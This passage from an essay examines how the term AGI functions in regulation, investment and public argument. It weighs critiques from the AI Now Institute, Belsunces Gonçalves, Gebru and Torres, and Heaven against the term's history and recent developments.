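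There are good practical reasons to leave the term out of laws. A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it starts, then check the figure against its own records afterwards. There is no accepted test for AGI. A law that applied only once AGI arrived would also give companies a reason to deny that they had built it, just as Microsoft had a reason to resist a declaration of AGI under its contract with OpenAI. From October 2025, even that contract set a computing-power limit on the models Microsoft could train if it used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before anyone had declared it.

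Computing power is still a crude measure of danger. Better methods let developers get the same abilities from less training, so a fixed threshold can miss a capable model, and a very large model may be harmless. Testing models directly helps, but only with the dangers that evaluators think to look for. The SAFE AI Act would instead limit the growth of capabilities, which could restrain an intelligence explosion. According to Hashim and colleagues, the government could in effect use the bill to ban fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, which is a long time if the forecasters who expect such automation in 2027 are right.

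### AGI as a story about the future

Critics object mainly to how talk of AGI affects other decisions. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" in 2025. Its clearest example was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate costs of data centres, arguing that people were not organised well enough to solve climate change anyway and that AGI had the best chance of solving it. In his argument, a benefit that nobody can yet estimate outweighs a cost that is already measurable. The institute also argued that expecting AGI gives governments an excuse not to regulate existing systems. It cited an AAAI survey in which 84 per cent of respondents thought that the neural-network designs behind large models were insufficient for AGI.

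Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain why promises about AGI last. Ordinary hype about a product fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" concerns a transformation of civilisation at some unspecified date, so its claims are nearly impossible to check now. Vagueness also lets different investors imagine different uses and lets companies change their plans after a failure. A narrowly defined technology such as insulin lacks this protection because people can test whether it works. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that companies and venture capitalists use this uncertainty to govern the future themselves, by presenting regulation as obsolete and their own leaders as the proper guardians of humanity.

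Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argued in 2024 that the push for AGI came out of a group of related ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). They traced these ideologies back to eugenics, and recommended building systems for specific tasks, which engineers can test properly. Their evidence includes writing by AGI's proponents. Globaia's online account of their paper quotes Ben Goertzel's 2010 prediction that people would develop "spacetime engineering and scientific 'future magic'". Adam Becker makes a related point in a book. According to Lawfare's review, he thinks that people who hope AI will fill the galaxy with human life and people who fear it will use humans as raw material share the same mistaken vision.

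Heaven's comparison of AGI to a conspiracy theory is the harshest. His *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (MIT Technology Review, 30 October 2025) calls a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". The philosopher Shannon Vallor told him that people are used to hearing that some technology is the future, but that AGI, unlike computers and the internet, doesn't exist. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) quotes another of his sources, the anthropologist of religion Jeremy Cohen, who saw "forms of magical thinking" in popular ideas about AGI. The comparison does fit in one respect, because believers can answer a failed forecast by moving the date.

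### How well the criticism fits the history

These accounts are least convincing about the term's origins. Belsunces Gonçalves dates the idea to the twenty-first century and writes that people who reject democratic regulation have championed it ever since. But Gubrud used the term in 1997, in a paper that called for international controls on weapons. The AI Now Institute gives the right year but describes the term as a response to expert systems, programs that followed hand-written rules. That description is closer to the work of Goertzel's group some five years later. Commercial interest also can't explain why people held on to the idea for more than a decade when it brought them little money or respect.

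Gebru and Torres offer a better explanation here, because belief can sustain a movement without money, and futurism did motivate Goertzel and Yudkowsky. But the aim of building AGI is as old as the Dartmouth proposal, and people who shared much of the same outlook drew opposite conclusions from it. OpenAI set out to build AGI, while MIRI wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. MIRI's position is hard to reconcile with the claim that longtermists as a group reject regulation.

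The criticism is stronger for the period after 2018. Investors in Safe Superintelligence, for example, were clearly paying for a promise. By March 2025 they had valued the company at $30 billion, although it had no product to sell and existed to build something nobody had built. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI fits the criticism less well. If The Information is right, Microsoft's executives put in $1 billion while thinking AGI was a fantasy, so they presumably wanted the technology that would come before it.

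The Microsoft contract also suggests that vagueness helps only up to a point. An undefined goal may attract investors, but once they have billions at stake, they want to know exactly what they own and for how long. Each revision of the contract replaced some uncertainty with a number, a procedure or a date. Belsunces Gonçalves's paper is theoretical and relies on statements by prominent people in the industry, so it can show how they talk about AGI but not how much investment depended on that talk.

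The AI Now Institute adds that warnings about extinction also help the companies by making their products sound powerful. This is plausible, and OpenAI's 2019 announcements did combine warnings of danger with fundraising. But the argument becomes weak if it treats every statement about AGI as promotion, because then no statement could be evidence against it. The American bills are a better test. The worry about machines escaping control has now led to proposals for licensing and for inspectors inside the laboratories, which companies would be unlikely to choose as advertising. However, none of the bills is law, and the institute can reasonably answer that the industry has so far benefited from the warnings without facing the restrictions.

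Whether an idea is true does not depend on who invented it or who profits from it. Oil companies had a financial interest in casting doubt on climate change, and makers of solar panels have one in taking it seriously, but the temperature record is the same for both. A financial interest is still a good reason to check a claim more carefully. If an AI company's chief executive says that AGI is two years away, people should look for evidence from someone who doesn't stand to profit from the claim.

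Some of that evidence has changed since the critics wrote. The AI Now Institute complained in 2025 that the industry's favourite tests measured only a narrow ability to answer closed-ended questions. It also cited scholars who argue that large models can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already created. By September 2026 an AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had no answer key. Either the scholars' claim is now wrong or "remix" includes much of what mathematicians do. Vallor's remark that AGI doesn't exist is still true by the stricter definitions. Heaven's phrase "unmoored from reality" is harder to defend, because researchers can now measure how close existing systems come to those definitions, even if they disagree about the scale.

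The political part of the criticism still applies as models improve. Data centres use electricity whether or not AGI arrives, and a government can regulate existing systems without first deciding when it will. If AGI does arrive, it will matter more who controls it, a question Altman now raises himself. The critics would point out that he runs one of the few companies that could benefit from how that question is settled.
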